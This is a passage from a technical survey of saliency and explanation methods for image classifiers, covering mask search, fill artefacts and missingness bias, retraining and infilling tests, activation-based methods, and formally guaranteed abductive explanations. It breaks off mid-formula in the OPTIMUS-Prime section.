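The penalties have a drawback of their own. Different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give different masks, and it is unclear which to prefer. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the area instead. For each area $a$, as a fraction of the image's $|\Omega|$ pixels, they searched the set $\mathcal{M}$ of sufficiently smooth masks for the one that best preserves the score:

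$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

To hold the mask to a target area, they sorted its values and penalised any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. They blurred the pixels outside the mask. They repeated the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and chose the smallest area that gave at least the original class score. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph.

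A separate search is run for each area, so the regions need not nest inside one another the way regions from a single heatmap must. But gradient search can miss the best mask, so the result does not prove that every smaller region would fail. Also, in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, nothing in the search favors showing both over showing just one.

*FAME*, from 2026, also searches by gradient, but it changes the pixels directly and so has no mask whose resolution limits the result.

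### Access to the network and number of runs

The next table counts the runs for one image, leaving out the forward methods' single run on the unaltered image.

| Method | Runs per image | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, for comparison | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | activations and gradients |
| Plain gradient, input times gradient, SWAG | 1 forward, 1 backward | gradients |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | weights and activations |
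| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | gradients |
| Superpixels at five scales (Seo and colleagues) | 62 forward | outputs only |
| Sliding occlusion, 16-pixel patch, steps of 8 | 729 forward | outputs only |
| LIME | about 1,000 forward | outputs only |
| RISE | 4,000 forward for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 | outputs only |
| Fixed-area masks, six areas (Fong and colleagues) | 9,600 forward and backward | gradients |

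Sliding occlusion, LIME and RISE work on any image classifier that returns a score, including one that a company offers only as an online service. Optimised masks also alter the image, but Fong and colleagues find each mask by 1,600 steps of gradient descent, which requires a network that can pass gradients back to its input. Someone with access only to the outputs would need a search that does not use gradients. Sakowicz nonetheless lists the fixed-area version among the black-box methods.

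## What hiding part of an image does to the network

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and the removal and keep tests all compare a network's output with and without part of the image. But a convolutional filter needs a number at every position it covers, so the software has to replace the hidden pixels with others. The change in score then comes both from losing the original pixels and from adding the new ones, and a single run cannot separate the two effects.

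### What each fill adds

Covering part of an image with grey or black creates edges, even though these colours look neutral to a person. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs only zeros on a row of pixels with values 50, 50, 50 and 50. If a grey patch with value 120 covers the last two pixels, the output becomes 0, 70, 0. The 70 marks an edge that was not in the photograph. *FAME* points out that some classes may have such edges among their features.

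The fill colour can also bias the network towards a class. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out the animal in photographs of prairie grouse, and ResNet-50 frequently labelled the pictures "black grouse".

The outline of the patch can reveal the object too. A black patch that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by cutting such patches into four quarters and moving each quarter to the opposite corner of the image. This kept the patch's colour and area the same but removed the outline and uncovered parts of the object. Accuracy should rise because parts of the object are visible, but it should rise less if the network had been relying on the outline. With black and grey patches, it rose much less for sunglasses and obelisks than it did with a method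 that hides the outline. For T-shirts it could even fall, which means the network did better with a shirt-shaped patch than with parts of the shirt showing.

Blur adds weaker edges but leaves colours and rough shapes in place, so a small drop in the score may mean that the evidence survived the blur. A generative model can fill the hidden region with something natural, but it may put back what the test was meant to remove. If the region contains a dog's snout, for example, the model will most likely paint another snout.

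### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how content is hidden rather than by its loss. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. They compared it with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, which processes an image as a set of patches and can therefore leave some out.

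Removing half the patches at random concentrated ResNet-50's predictions in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, they had little to do with the picture, as measured by distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

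Filling the hidden area with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very large patches also reduced it, and superpixels still produced it. A transformer that received black patches instead of skipping them also had much less bias than ResNet-50, so part of the difference between the two networks comes from their architecture.

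Jain and colleagues then looked at what the bias does to explanations. They ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. They also ran a removal test on four rankings of the patches:

- LIME's ranking for the network under test
- LIME's ranking for a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start
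- LIME's ranking for the transformer
- a random ranking

All four rankings changed ResNet-50's predicted label at about the same rate. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search did no better than the random ranking. When black squares change the label wherever they are placed, a removal test cannot distinguish a correct heatmap from an incorrect one.

### When random removal does the most damage

In a similar experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid more and more of each image, plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the fraction hidden, and measured the area under the curve. A small area means accuracy fell early. The last column shows their own method, layer masking, which keeps hidden pixels out of the network's calculations.

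| Order of removal, 16 by 16 patches | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, accuracy fell fastest under random removal, although it should fall fastest when the most salient patches are removed first. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that random removal leaves scattered squares that look like a maze or a crossword, while salient patches tend to lie together. Mucsányi and colleagues likewise argue that random removal should be the least effective way to take information out of an image, and that it lowers accuracy so quickly only because it adds misleading patterns. With layer masking, accuracy fell fastest when the most salient patches were removed first, as expected.

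A deletion curve that uses square patches could therefore score a scattered, uninformative heatmap better than a compact, accurate one. The score depends heavily on the shape of the patches. When the same authors hid superpixels with grey, the area under the curve was 0.418 for random removal and 0.234 for removing the most salient first, which is the right order. Missingness bias weakens a removal test but does not always make it useless.

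### Overinterpretation

The keep test has a related problem, because it fills most of the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels $S$ that keeps a network confident:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq 0.99$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ set to the average value of the dataset. They worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, and removed pixels by backward selection:

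1. Hide each remaining pixel in turn and record the confidence.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until the pixels are in order of importance, and keep the smallest set of the last survivors that reaches the threshold.

On average, less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of 1,024 pixels, was enough. These pixels look like meaningless dots to a person. Although the networks had trained on whole photographs, they classified images that kept only 5% of their pixels as accurately as the originals. Their average confidence was slightly higher, by 0.012 to 0.035 depending on the network. Backward selection would take over a billion runs of the network on a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to choose many pixels to hide at once. The remaining pixels were often at the borders of the picture.

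Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks overinterpret their input, meaning that they assign classes with high confidence based on patterns without visible content. Their best support is that new networks trained on the dots alone lost little accuracy on the dots of unseen test images. The same held for ImageNet with 10% of the pixels. A pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is a real feature of the data, so an ordinary network could have learned it. On this reading, a heatmap of scattered dots would accurately show what the network relies on, even if the dots look meaningless to a person.

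Alternatively, the search may have produced inputs that the networks had never learned to handle. Carter and colleagues stress that the kept pixels are unaltered, unlike those in adversarial examples, but the other 95% are a flat colour that no training photograph contained. Backward selection tries about half a million altered versions of each CIFAR-10 image and at every step keeps the one with the highest confidence. A search that large can find quirks in how one network reacts to flat colour.

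The transfer results fit this second reading. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random start, reached 25.8% on the same images, a ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns for a network to learn. That would also explain the drop, so the transfer results don't show which explanation is correct.

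The retraining evidence also has a weakness. The first network's predicted label determines which pixels are kept, so their positions may reveal the label, as the sunglasses-shaped patch did. A new network could learn to use the positions and ignore the colours. Training on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted white, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the positions.

The study shows that the dots are sufficient on a flat background, but not that the network relied on them in the full photograph, where the rest of the object was also visible. One check would be to hide only the dots in the original, although this also needs a fill. Another would be to change the background and see whether the label stays the same. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) did this on ImageNet and two other datasets, starting from small sufficient regions. For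 one photograph of an ibex, four different fills led to four regions. EfficientNet-V2 labelled each of them "ibex", although none contained any part of the animal.

### Retraining after removal

One way to deal with a network's unfamiliarity with flat patches is to train a new network on images that contain them. Hooker and colleagues proposed such a method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in 2018. ROAR hides the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network of the same design on the altered images, and records its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on images with patches, a fall in accuracy means that the hidden pixels held information that the visible ones lack.

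Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches hidden. The retrained network's predictions stayed the same for much longer as patches were removed. The four rankings now also produced different results in the removal test, and removing patches in the order LIME gave for the network under test changed the predictions fastest, as it should.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of the new network. Suppose the original network recognises cars by their wheels, and a heatmap marks the wheels. With the wheels hidden in every training image, the new network learns to use headlights instead, and its accuracy stays high. ROAR then scores the heatmap poorly, even though it is correct. The test can show that the marked pixels carry information about the class that is hard to replace, but not that the original network used them.

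Retraining may also make the outline problem worse. If a method marks bird-shaped regions in pictures of birds, the new network can learn that a bird-shaped hole means "bird". Retraining is also slow. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50, so comparing six methods at five levels of removal would take about 600 hours.

Some networks have already been trained on images partly covered with grey, to improve their accuracy. For one such network, EfficientNet, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey worked better than layer masking for hiding random patches, with an area of 0.661 against 0.561. Nobody has to replace such a network. But a ResNet-50 trained in a similar way still used the outline of a grey patch when predicting classes such as sunglasses.

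### Filling from the neighbours

ROAD (Remove And Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to hide the outline and needs no retraining. It sets every hidden pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some of those neighbours are hidden too, so the software solves for all of them together. In a row of four pixels with the values 10, $a$, $b$ and 40, where the middle two are hidden, the equations are

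$$a = \frac{10+b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a+40}{2}$$

and the solution is $a = 20$ and $b = 30$. The fill runs smoothly from one side of the hole to the other, without the jump that a grey patch creates. ROAD then adds a little noise, because exact averages are smoother than real photographs and could themselves show where the hole was.

ROAD tests the original network, so a fall in the score reflects the behaviour of the network one wants to explain. But it fills each hole with a guess at what was there. When the hole is small and on an evenly coloured surface, the guess is nearly right and restores the evidence that was supposed to be removed. The middle of a large hole becomes a smooth blur that photographs rarely contain, so the network again receives an unfamiliar input. ROAD is therefore most convincing for holes that are large enough to remove a feature but small enough to blend in, and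 no single size meets both conditions for every image.

### Carrying the mask through the layers

Layer masking changes the calculation instead of the picture. The network receives the image together with a mask that records which positions are visible, and both pass through every layer:

1. Before each convolution, set the hidden cells to zero. Then fill a strip along the edge of the hole, at least as wide as the filter, with averages of the neighbouring visible cells.
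2. Run the convolution.
3. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one cell under its filter was visible.
4. Where the network adds a block's input to its output, as ResNets do, keep only the cells that are visible in both.
5. At the final average pooling, divide by the visible share of the grid. If 10 of 49 cells are visible, the plain average would shrink to about a fifth, and the division restores it.

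The strip in step 1 prevents the false edges that appear when visible cells border zeros. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removal, the area under the accuracy curve for ResNet-50 was 0.388 with black fill, 0.440 with grey and 0.560 with layer masking. Without the strip, layer masking scored 0.450, hardly better than grey.

Layer masking also improved LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches (of 196) that LIME scored highest and measured ResNet-50's remaining accuracy on 512 images. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had used black fill to score the patches, 60.9% with grey and 33.4% with layer masking. The result is fairly strong because the final check used grey for all three, which should have favoured the grey version of LIME. It also shows that removing square patches can reveal differences between some heatmaps, although Jain and colleagues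 saw none between theirs.

Chanchal and colleagues propose a simpler procedure, ConvAD. After a convolution, it computes the share of each cell's inputs that were visible. If that share is at or below a threshold $\tau$, it sets the cell to zero in all the feature maps. Chanchal and colleagues prove that the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original when nothing is hidden, and they object that layer masking offers no such guarantee.

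ConvAD lets some hidden content through. In the published algorithm, the first convolution runs on the unaltered photograph, so a filter at the edge of the hole mixes visible and hidden pixels. The experiments set $\tau$ to 0, which keeps all these mixed cells. A higher threshold would discard more of them, but also the visible evidence they contain. If the hidden pixels are scattered, filters straddle an edge almost everywhere, so there is no clear way to choose which cells to switch off. ConvAD also leaves zeros next to active cells, without the strip that made a large difference to layer masking.

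Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on ResNet-50, RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2 with 150 images from each of three datasets. They searched for small regions sufficient for the network's original label, pasted each one onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other classes, and counted how often the label stayed the same. ConvAD's regions kept the label 30 to 40% more often on average than regions found with constant fills or layer masking. On photographs of other classes, the label stayed the same only about one time in five, even for regions required to keep 90% of the original confidence.

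ConvAD's regions were also larger, which by itself makes the label more likely to stay the same. At the same 90% requirement, they covered 23.8% of an ImageNet photograph for ResNet-50, compared with 11.0 to 21.8% for constant fills. For RegNetY, they covered 15.9%, compared with 6.3 to 10.2%. Chanchal and colleagues themselves discount the good results of one layer masking variant because its regions were so large. ConvAD's regions overlap only partly with those from constant fills, so it does more than enlarge them. Only a comparison at equal area could show how much of its lead comes from better locations.

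### Whether activation methods avoid the problem

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM run the network on the unaltered photograph, so they use the activations that the image produces. Other latent-space methods change the activations. Ablation-CAM sets a whole feature map to zero, and Rao and colleagues slid a patch over the grids of deeper layers.

How much a zeroed activation distorts the result depends on the layers that follow. After the last grid of ResNet-50, only an average and a weighted sum remain, so setting a cell to zero lowers the logit by exactly that cell's contribution, however unnatural the resulting grid. In an earlier grid, the zeros enter further convolutions, which may respond to them as if they were a feature. ReLUs and border padding make zeros common, but a block of them across all the feature maps in the middle of an image is unusual. The weak result for layer masking without its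 strip suggests that such blocks do distort the output of later layers. The evidence is indirect, since that experiment zeroed the same region at every layer, while Ablation-CAM zeroes one map at a single layer.

Replacing activations with their averages can still produce an unrealistic combination of values. Suppose one feature map responds to beaks that point left and another to beaks that point right, so a photograph of one bird gives the values (1, 0) or (0, 1). If both directions are equally common, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which no photograph of a single bird produces.

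The usual tests of a region hide pixels, regardless of how the method found the region. Chanchal and colleagues turned heatmaps from Grad-CAM and LIME into sufficient regions, using different fills for the hidden pixels. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that had to stay visible to keep at least 90% of the original confidence.

| What replaced the hidden part | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM (%) | ResNet-50, LIME (%) | RegNetY, Grad-CAM (%) | RegNetY, LIME (%) |
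|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest pixel value | 46.4 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 23.4 |
| Highest pixel value | 51.4 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 25.1 |
| Average pixel value | 34.2 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Zero | 27.5 | 13.7 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| Nothing (ConvAD) | 51.1 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 14.6 |

Grad-CAM does not use a fill to compute its heatmap, yet for ResNet-50 its region took up 27.5% of the image with one constant fill and 51.4% with another. LIME's regions were smaller than Grad-CAM's for ResNet-50 with all five fills, but for RegNetY the order depended on the fill. Grad-CAM's regions were smaller with the lowest and highest values, LIME's were smaller with zero and with ConvAD, and the two were equal with the average. LIME's own heatmaps depend on the fill, which explains some of this variation.

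## Methods that use both activations and pixels

Grad-CAM leaves the image unaltered, but its map must be upsampled to the image's resolution. RISE measures how masking the image changes the network's output, but it chooses the masks at random, regardless of which parts the network responds to. Some later methods use the activations to decide which pixels to hide. Others restrict the activations first and then look for the pixels that produced them. In a separate line of work, researchers have looked for sets of features that provably guarantee the label, first among pixels and more recently among activations.

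### Feature maps as masks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replace RISE's random masks with the network's own feature maps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each enlarged map $H_k$, run the network on the result and record the logit.
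4. Subtract the logit of a baseline image $x_b$, and turn the differences into weights that add up to 1:

$$S_k = f_c(x \odot H_k) - f_c(x_b), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

5. Add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero.

Step 3 takes one run per feature map, or 512 runs for the last layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. The baseline does not affect the weights, because it cancels out in the second formula. The exponentials exaggerate differences, so a map whose masked image scores 5 points higher gets 148 times the weight. Because every weight is positive, the heatmap cannot show evidence against a class.

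Wang and colleagues distrust gradients as weights for activation maps. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the largest of three weights to the map over an animal's head, although showing only that area raised the class score the least. They then ran a keep test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, multiplying each photograph by its heatmap, with half the pixels muted, and comparing the network's confidence before and after.

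| Method | Average drop in confidence (%) | Images where confidence rose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask (Fong and Vedaldi) | 63.5 | 5.3 |
| RISE | 47.0 | 14.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8 | 19.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5 | 18.9 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5 | 30.6 |

The lead is large, but the test almost repeats step 3, because Score-CAM gives more weight to maps that keep the class score high when multiplied by the image, and the test multiplies the image by a sum of those maps. A removal test would have been more independent.

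Score-CAM's weights also don't measure how much each feature contributes to the logit. Suppose one map responds to white fur, and the last layer has a weight of zero for that map when it computes the logit for "Samoyed". The map is active all over the dog, so the masked image shows the whole dog, including its face, and the network gives "Samoyed" a high score. Score-CAM therefore gives the map a large weight, where CAM would give it zero, and the heatmap spreads from the face to the body.

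The same mechanism explains why Score-CAM highlighted the dead zone in the masked VGG16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. An activation map that responds to both animals produces a mask that shows both. The upper animal produces the class score, which sets a single weight for the whole map, so the heatmap highlights the lower animal too.

### Limiting what a layer passes on

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, leave the image alone and hide activations behind noise. They replace each activation $R$ in a chosen layer with a mixture:

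$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the activation's usual mean and standard deviation. With $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and with $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. A search then looks for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

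The first term rises when the network predicts the label less accurately. The second term is the amount of information that still passes, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Schulz and colleagues measure the information by how far the distribution of $Z$ differs from pure noise. Both distributions are normal, so the amount for one activation works out as

$$I = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 t^2 - 1}{2}\right]\ \text{bits}, \qquad t = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

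At $\lambda = 0$, an activation passes no bits. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an average activation passes 0.46 bits, and one two standard deviations above average passes 1.18. Summing the bits over all feature maps gives a score for each grid cell, and bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the image's size. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

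The search takes ten steps, each on ten noisy copies of the image, so it runs the network 100 times. Alternatively, a second network can learn from all the ImageNet training images to predict $\lambda$, so a new image needs no search. In both versions, Schulz and colleagues blur $\lambda$ over neighbouring cells. Without the blur, the per-image search produced a grid pattern, because pooling and strides skip some cells.

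The method outperformed ten others in five of the six combinations of three tests and two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One of the tests degrades the image in the order given by the heatmap. The researchers also used this test to choose their own method's settings but kept the other methods at the settings their authors had suggested, so the lead on that test is partly a result of tuning.

### What zero bits guarantees

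The formula can overestimate the information that passes through a cell but can't underestimate it, so a score of zero means that none passes. If the network still produces the label, it can do so without that cell. In most heatmaps, a dark area doesn't guarantee that the network can do without that part of the image.

Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use a cell with a score of zero when there is no noise. For the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the search can replace $x_1$ with noise and let $x_2$ through. $x_1$ then scores zero, although both inputs play the same role in the network. In a picture of a locomotive, zero bits on the engine would show that the rails are enough for the label, but not that the network had ignored the engine.

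The number of bits also depends on $\beta$. If $k$ is the number of activations in the layer, a $\beta$ of $1000/k$ or more removes all the information and lowers the probability of the correct class to 0. Smaller values preserve more of it. Bit counts for two images are comparable only if both were computed with the same $\beta$.

Noise with the usual mean and variance probably disturbs later layers less than a block of zeros would. But each activation gets its own noise, so the resulting combination of values may be one that no photograph produces.

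The guarantee applies to cells, so drawing the cells' values on the image brings back the problem of receptive fields. For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues use the 28 by 28 grid, where each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels but has a receptive field more than 90 pixels wide, so a pixel near the centre of the image lies in the receptive fields of over a hundred cells. A pixel under a cell with zero bits can therefore still supply evidence through neighbouring cells.

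*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to the pixels. It places a bottleneck on the input that lets through only the input features associated with the predictive activations. The resulting map is much finer and needs no enlargement, and the method does not depend on the network's architecture. However, the pixel map depends on which activations were selected in the layer. If that selection suppressed one of two redundant features, nothing makes the pixel map include it.

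### Matching the activations of the whole image

A small region can keep the label for reasons unrelated to how the network processed the full photograph, as the dots of Carter and colleagues may have done. Two papers from September 2025 therefore require the masked image to reproduce the network's internal activations as well. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, introduced the method, and *EXP-CAM* (2025), by the same authors, applies it to more networks. For each image, they train a small autoencoder from scratch to output a mask $m$, which takes seconds. The explanation is the masked image $e = m \odot x$. Training minimises a weighted sum of seven terms:

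| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d(\phi_\ell(x), \phi_\ell(e))$ | activations that differ from the original ones |
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y(e)$ | losing the label |
| KL divergence | $D_{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(e))$ | changes in the probabilities of all classes |
| Area | $\lVert m\rVert_1$ | visible pixels |
| Binarisation | $\lVert m-m^2\rVert_1$ | mask values between 0 and 1 |
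| Total variation | sum of differences between neighbouring mask values | scattered pixels |
| Robustness | $-\log p_y(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot r)$ | losing the label when noise $r$ fills the hidden part |

Here $\phi_\ell$ stands for the activations of layer $\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ is that layer's weight, $d$ measures distance, $p$ is the list of class probabilities, and $y$ is the label of the original image.

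For a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and ResNet-18's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. For an otter, about 2% was enough. In a photograph of a wooden toilet seat that the network had labelled "paintbrush", the mask kept the decorative print.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Suhail and colleagues preserved the label and the confidence for every class while keeping only about 1 to 2% of the pixels, or 8 to 16 of an image's 784. But this result comes from one custom three-layer network, and the paper shows sample digits without reporting how many were tested or what share kept their label. Digits are also an easy case for a mask because their background is already black, so multiplying it by zero changes nothing. The gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 stays visible in $e$ without counting towards the area, and only the robustness term penalizes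 the mask for this.

The evidence on photographs consists of selected examples. Suhail and colleagues set the weights separately for most of them, and the weight on area ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. A higher weight gives a smaller region, so the size of the region is partly the user's choice. The comparisons with Grad-CAM show only that the new regions are smaller and sharper. They include no removal test, so they don't establish whether the network relied on those regions.

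The small masks also probably do not preserve the network's behaviour, because the confidence for the dog doubled from about 0.26 when it should have stayed near that value. With only the activation-matching losses, the mask covered nearly the whole image. The other loss terms shrink it, and neither paper reports how closely the activations still match when the mask covers only 5% of the image.

### Sets of pixels that guarantee the label

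A keep test fills the hidden part with one colour or a few samples of noise, and another fill might change the label. An abductive explanation removes this uncertainty by requiring the label to survive every possible fill. For an image $v$ with label $c$, it is a set $E$ of pixels such that

$$\forall x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \ \text{for all } i \in E\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

where $\kappa$ is the classifier, and such that no smaller set contained in $E$ has this property. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) applied the idea to neural networks. It distinguishes sets from which no pixel can go (subset-minimal) from sets with the fewest pixels of all (cardinality-minimal), which can be far harder to find.

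*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several abductive explanations. If a network gives its label whenever $x_1 + x_2 \geq 1$, and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, then $x_1$ alone is an explanation, and so is $x_2$ alone. The definition does not determine which of them is the region the network relied on.

The standard search starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a program called a verifier checks whether any values of the free pixels could change the label. If none could, the pixel stays free. The search takes one check per pixel, and each check is an NP-complete problem, for which no fast general method is known.

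Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike. They bound the error from merging, so any set of pixels that guarantees the label in the smaller network also guarantees it in the original. If the smaller network is too crude to decide a check, they split some of the merged neurons again. This cut the average time for an MNIST image from 208 to 122 seconds, but the average for a small photograph of a traffic sign was still nearly three hours.

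They also tested two faster methods that do not use a verifier. Anchors, which samples random fills, found sets that guaranteed the label for 25% of MNIST images and 3% of CIFAR-10 images. SIS, the kind of backward selection that Carter and colleagues used, did so for 22% and 0%. Sets that pass a keep test with sampled fills therefore seldom guarantee the label.

To make the checks feasible, these studies let the free pixels change only slightly. *FAME*, a 2026 method by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (unrelated to Zhang and Günther's method of the same name), allows each MNIST pixel to change by 0.05. For a convolutional network, it finds sets of 114 pixels on average, about 15% of the image, in 34 seconds. VERIX+, an established program, returned 160 pixels in 57 seconds. Even though the other pixels barely change, FAME's sets are at least seven times as large as the 8 to 16 pixels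 in *EXP-CAM*'s. The networks differ, but the gap makes it unlikely that so few pixels would guarantee a label however the rest of the image was filled in.

With such a small range, the sets measure something different from the keep test, because the free pixels remain visible and the guarantee covers only slight changes to them. If no slight change anywhere in the image can alter the label, no pixel needs fixing and the smallest sufficient set is empty. Boumazouza and colleagues leave such images out of their averages. An empty region clearly can't describe what the network used, so the sets show where the label is vulnerable to slight changes more than what the network based it on.

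### Abductive explanations over latent features

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, argue that single pixels are also the wrong unit for a human reader. They apply the definition to the latent features of ProtoPNet, whose logits are weighted sums of the similarities between grid cells and stored prototypes. The condition now concerns the output of the encoder $f$, which turns the image into a grid of cells:

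$$\forall x:\quad \phi_E\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

where $\phi_E$ is a condition on the latent features in $E$ that the original image satisfies. An example from Soria and colleagues shows why ProtoPNet's own explanations do not meet this standard. A network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes:

| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
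|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet explains the label by the most similar prototype, the royal beak. But another picture could have similarity scores of 8 for the same royal beak, 6 for an emperor beak and 7 for a neck patch. Its logit for emperor would be 137, so the network would label it "emperor" even though the royal beak would still be the most similar prototype.

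The simplest of their algorithms adds prototypes in order of similarity until the label is certain:

1. Fix the royal beak at 8. It was the highest, so every other similarity is between 0 and 8. In the worst case for royal, the three prototypes that favour emperor are at 8 and the crest is at 0. Emperor then wins by 216 to 120.
2. Fix the neck patch at 3 as well. The remaining similarities are now at most 3, and in the worst case royal wins by 95 to 81. The label is certain, and the search stops.

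The sufficient explanation is therefore "a strong royal beak, and nothing else above 3". The second prototype is evidence for the wrong class, but it still belongs in the explanation because its low value rules out a stronger rival.

Two other algorithms work with pairs of one cell and one prototype, and use the distances between prototypes. The first uses the triangle inequality. If a cell is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the cell must be between 4 and 6 from B. The algorithm adds pairs until these limits guarantee the label, then removes every pair it can do without. The second uses intersecting spheres instead of the triangle inequality. None of the three algorithms needs a verifier, because the last layer is linear and the worst case is easy to calculate.

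Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets. The table gives the average explanation size for four of the datasets, using the triangle inequality for the pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs, correct label | Pairs, wrong label | Prototypes, correct label | Prototypes, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 671 | 98,000 | 217 | 352 |
| Oxford Pet | 749 | 18,130 | 68 | 123 |
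| Stanford Cars | 992 | 31,634 | 12 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 62 |

A conventional ProtoPNet explanation with ten prototypes was too short on average for every dataset except MNIST. When the network mislabelled a bird, the explanation contained all 98,000 pairings of the 2,000 prototypes with the 49 cells. Soria and colleagues accept that people cannot read explanations this large, but they regard the size as a finding about prototype networks, which earlier work had called interpretable by design.

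The calculation may make the sets larger than necessary. Its worst case allows any combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no image could produce. The removal step stops when the limits no longer prove the label, so the sets are minimal only for this proof, and smaller sets might still be sufficient.

### OPTIMUS-Prime

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, extend the approach to networks without prototypes and draw the result on the image. They need a linear last layer and inputs to it that cannot leave a fixed range, here 0 to 1. Each input $z_q$ is the average of one feature map. For a rival class $k$, let $\Delta_q^{(k)}$ be the weight of input $q$ for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and let $\delta^{(k)}$ be the difference between the two biases. If the inputs in a set $S$ keep their values and the others can take any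 value in the range, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

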